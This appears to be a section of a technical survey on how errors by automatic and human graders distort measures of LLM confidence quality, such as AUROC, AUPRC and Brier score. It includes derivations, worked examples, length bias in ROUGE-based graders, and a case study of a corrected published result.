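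Other graders make the opposite mistake and accept wrong responses. In *VisualNeedle* (2026), a test of visual search in crowded images, human reviewers checked 1,800 automatically graded responses. The automatic grader had accepted 61 wrong responses and rejected only 3 right ones.

### Errors unrelated to confidence

Suppose a share $a$ of the answers graded right are truly right, and a share $b$ of those graded wrong are truly wrong. Suppose also that among truly right answers, the misgraded ones have the same distribution of confidence as the rest, and likewise among truly wrong answers. AUROC compares a random answer graded right with a random answer graded wrong. With $A$ for the true AUROC, there are four possibilities:

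| Answer graded right is truly | Answer graded wrong is truly | Share of pairs | Chance that the first scores higher, ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | $ab$ | $A$ |
| right | right | $a(1-b)$ | $1/2$ |
| wrong | wrong | $(1-a)b$ | $1/2$ |
| wrong | right | $(1-a)(1-b)$ | $1-A$ |

Multiplying the last two columns, adding up the rows and subtracting one half gives

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{observed}} - \tfrac12 = (a+b-1)\left(\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - \tfrac12\right).$$

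With $a = 0.95$, $b = 0.80$ and a true AUROC of 0.85, the factor is 0.75 and the evaluator observes $0.5 + 0.75 \times 0.35 = 0.76$. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon et al., 2015) proves the same relation for classifiers trained on mislabelled data.

When several confidence methods score the same answers, $a$ and $b$ are the same for all of them, so unrelated errors don't change the expected order of the methods as long as $a + b$ is greater than 1. But the errors do shrink the differences between methods. A true gap of 0.04 becomes 0.03 in this case, so it takes more answers to detect. Unrelated errors can change the expected order when comparing models, because each model has its own $a$ and $b$.

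Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, simulated models with true AUROCs between 0.5 and 1 and flipped 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels at random. The results matched their formula for data with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, in which flipping a share $p$ of the labels lowers a true AUROC of $A$ by $p(2A-1)$. This is the formula above with $a = b = 1-p$. With 10% of labels flipped, a perfect model's AUROC drops from 1 to 0.90, while a model with no discrimination stays at 0.5.

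Amit and colleagues also calculate the worst case, in which the errors fall on the answers where they distort AUROC the most. With 10% of labels wrong, AUROC could then shift by up to 0.2, even for a model whose true AUROC is mediocre.

### Why the rarer class suffers most

The shares $a$ and $b$ depend on the model's accuracy as well as on the grader. Suppose a grader misjudges 5% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, at random. For a true AUROC of 0.85, the results are:

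| Accuracy | $a$ | $b$ | Observed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.815 |
| 80% | 0.987 | 0.826 | 0.785 |
| 95% | 0.997 | 0.500 | 0.674 |
| 99% | 0.999 | 0.161 | 0.556 |

At 99% accuracy, 10 of 1,000 answers are wrong. The grader also rejects about 50 of the 990 right answers, so most of the answers it marks wrong are right, and AUROC is close to chance. With the same grader, a stronger model can therefore appear to have worse discrimination only because a larger share of its answers marked wrong are right.

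Ielanskyi and colleagues give the formula $A(1-2p)+p$ for the observed AUROC when labels are flipped at random with probability $p$. The formula holds only when half the answers are right. For the model with 95% accuracy, it gives 0.815, but the correct value is 0.674.

AUPRC for errors is fragile for the same reason. In the earlier example of 64 answers, 60 right and 4 wrong, suppose the grader marks three right answers as wrong. The effect depends on how confident the model was in them:

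| Right answers graded wrong | AUROC | AUPRC for errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 0.580 |
| Three with a confidence of 0.99 | 0.472 | 0.379 |
| Three with a confidence of 0.50 | 0.863 | 0.553 |

The three false errors are three of the seven terms in the average that defines AUPRC for errors. If their confidence is 0.99, a reviewer who starts with the least confident answers reaches them last, when precision is 7/64. Even a score that ranked all four real errors first would have an AUPRC of only 0.62. The false errors also distort AUROC, which falls below 0.5 here.

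Bad grading can also make the confidence scores look better than they are. In the last row, the misgraded answers have low confidence, and AUROC rises from 0.792 to 0.863. If the grader had picked the three misgraded answers at random, AUROC would have averaged 0.667.

### Answer length as a shared bias

Grading errors are related to confidence when some property of the answer affects both. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that length is one such property. The probability of a whole answer falls with every added token, so long answers get low confidence. Many graders penalize length too. ROUGE-L F1, for example, finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share, and divides twice its length by the total number of words in both. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores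 1, but "The capital of France is Paris" scores only $2/7$, or 0.29. Most of the earlier studies that Santilli and colleagues list for this grader count an answer as correct only if it scores at least 0.5, so they would mark the longer answer wrong.

A long correct answer is then graded as wrong and also has low confidence, as in the last row of the table above. This inflates the AUROC of any score that falls as answers get longer.

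Santilli and colleagues tested eight confidence methods with seven graders, on four question sets and four models with about seven billion parameters each. The models had to answer in one complete sentence. For 450 of the answers, four people judged whether the answer meant the same as the reference. The table gives the graders' agreement with these people as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and the Spearman correlation between their scores and answer length:

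| Grader | Agreement with people | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.1 | 0.45 to 0.47 | −0.7 |
| BERTScore (similarity of word embeddings) | 0.13 to 0.16 | −0.7 |
| ROUGE-L recall (share of the reference found in the answer) | 0.71 to 0.75 | 0.0 |
| AlignScore (a model trained to check consistency) | 0.82 to 0.87 | −0.1 |
| Language model as judge | 0.80 to 0.85 | 0.0 |

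The people agreed with one another at 0.83 to 0.86, so the two model-based graders were about as good as another person.

The choice of grader changed which confidence methods ranked highest. Answer length, used as a confidence score, was competitive under graders based on word overlap or embeddings but ranked last when AlignScore or a language model was the judge. The ranks of whole-answer probability, perplexity (which corrects for length) and probes also varied widely. The three graders with little or no length bias gave more stable rankings.

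Santilli and colleagues recommend using language models as judges, but advise checking them against human graders on each new task. In their study, the human graders had to rely on the reference answer and ignore their own knowledge, so a judge's agreement with them can't reveal mistakes in the references. Such mistakes were a large source of error in Feng and colleagues' data. A judge can also share a bias with the confidence score, particularly if the same model produces both the grades and the confidence scores.

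### A finding that depended on the grader

In 2026, Jon-Paul Cacioli withdrew a main result of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* after finding a length bias in its grader. The study tested four open models with seven to nine billion parameters. Each answered 5,000 TriviaQA questions and 3,000 from Natural Questions at seven temperature settings, for 224,000 trials in total. The confidence score was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

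Besides AUROC, Cacioli reports how much of the uncertainty about correctness the confidence score removes:

$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\,\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}.$$

$H$ is the entropy of the labels, which for accuracy $p$ is $-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$. $I$ is the mutual information, the average drop in this entropy once the confidence is known. The ratio $I/H$ is 0 if confidence carries no information about correctness and 1 if it fully determines correctness. Splitting the ten-answer example into the five most confident answers, four of them right, and the five least confident, two of them right, lowers the entropy from 0.971 bits to an average of 0.846, so the ratio is $0.125/0.971 = 0.13$.

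Cacioli used eight confidence bins and subtracted the measure's average value for shuffled labels, because small samples inflate it. Unlike the M-ratio, which relies on meta-$d'$, the measure also works for open questions. However, it ignores direction, so a confidence score that always ranked wrong answers first could still get 1.

The original grader accepted exact matches and close spellings. When Cacioli compared it with 1,200 human judgments, it had missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. It failed when a right answer appeared inside a longer sentence, and some models wrote much longer answers than others. The corrected grader also accepts answers that contain a reference answer, which raised agreement with people from 0.76 to 0.86. On TriviaQA, at a temperature of 1, the results changed as follows:

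| Model | Accuracy: old | Corrected | AUROC: old | Corrected | Information: old | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B base | 0.428 | 0.478 | 0.839 | 0.847 | 0.292 | 0.300 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.427 | 0.560 | 0.855 | 0.792 | 0.328 | 0.206 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 0.543 | 0.584 | 0.831 | 0.833 | 0.276 | 0.263 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.600 | 0.627 | 0.747 | 0.760 | 0.143 | 0.151 |

Correcting the grades moved Mistral from lowest to second-lowest in accuracy and from first to third in AUROC. Random grading errors can't explain its old AUROC of 0.855. About 23% of the Mistral answers that the old grader rejected count as right after the correction. If these errors had been unrelated to confidence, they would, by the formula, have lowered AUROC from its corrected value of 0.792 to about 0.72. They raised it instead, so the wrongly rejected answers must have tended to have low confidence.

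Earlier versions of the paper reported that less accurate models had more informative confidence, with a rank correlation of −1.00. After the correction, the correlation was −0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.00 on Natural Questions, and Cacioli no longer claims an inverse link. Even −0.80 is weak evidence with only four models, because random orderings give a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, a third of the time.

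Other results held up. For all four models, confidence was least informative on science and technology questions. Models with more informative confidence also gained more accuracy when they withheld the less confident half of their answers, from 17 percentage points for Gemma to 26 for the Llama base model. The information measure ranked the models in the same order as AUROC on both question sets, so AUROC alone would have supported the same conclusions.

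The corrected labels still contain errors. In a further check of 630 answers from seven models, about 18% of the answers that the new grader rejected were right, and this share differed between models by a factor of 2.4. So small differences in the corrected table may not be real.

### Calibration measures and the choice of a correction

Grading errors also affect ECE and the Brier score. A grader that rejects right answers makes the model look less accurate, and therefore more overconfident, than it is. Recalibrating on these labels then lowers the model's confidence too far.

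Suppose a right answer has a confidence of 1.00, which recalibration lowers to 0.72. With the true label, the squared errors are 0 and 0.08, so the original score is better. If the grader marks the answer wrong, they are 1 and 0.52, and the recalibrated score seems better. In general, for two sets of scores $c$ and $c'$, Feng and colleagues show that grading errors change the difference in Brier score between them by

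$$-\frac{2}{n}\sum_i (c_i-c'_i)(\hat y_i-y_i),$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the grader's label and $y_i$ the true one. An error matters only where the two scores differ, and many small errors in one direction can add up.

In their pilot study, Feng and colleagues used exact-match labels to fit and choose corrections for two models. On 141 new answers, the chosen scores had a Brier score 0.239 better than the models' original verbalized confidence when exact match graded the answers, but 0.103 worse when people did. With the chosen scores, a system that accepted only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8 would have accepted 57 fewer right answers per 100 and rejected only 8 more wrong ones. On a second set of questions, the difference under human grading was just 0.017, and its 95% interval included zero.

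### Reducing the distortion

To estimate $a$ and $b$, people can check a sample of the answers graded right and a sample of those graded wrong. If the grading errors are unrelated to confidence, dividing the observed AUROC's distance from 0.5 by $a+b-1$ gives the true AUROC's distance from 0.5. The samples need to be fairly large. In the case with a true AUROC of 0.85, checking 100 answers graded wrong would leave a standard error of 0.04 on $b$, and an error of that size in $b$ alone would move the corrected AUROC to 0.83 or 0.87. The same check can test whether the errors are unrelated to confidence, by comparing the model's confidence in right answers that were misgraded with its confidence in the other right answers.

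Using several judges reduces random variation. Ielanskyi and colleagues computed AUROC separately with each judge's labels and averaged the results, and found that four judges roughly halved the standard deviation compared with one. Averaging also makes it harder to pick a grader that favours a particular method. When they chose the most favourable grader, a score based on the least probable token was among the top three methods on 50% of question sets, up from 12.5% with the averaged judges. But averaging can't remove errors that all the judges share, such as those caused by an incomplete list of reference answers.

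Tasks with a single checkable answer avoid most of the problem. Amit and colleagues built a benchmark of generated tasks, such as matrix multiplication, in which a program has the correct value for every part of the output. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compares numbers and option letters exactly, so the length of the reasoning does not affect the comparison. According to the paper, however, length bias can return if the grader counts unreadable answers as wrong and long responses are more often unreadable.

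*MCQA-Eval* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) takes the options of multiple-choice questions and computes a model's confidence in each one as if the model had written it as a free-text answer. The correctness labels are then known in advance. But the model didn't choose these answers, so the result may not carry over to the mistakes it makes when it writes its own answers.
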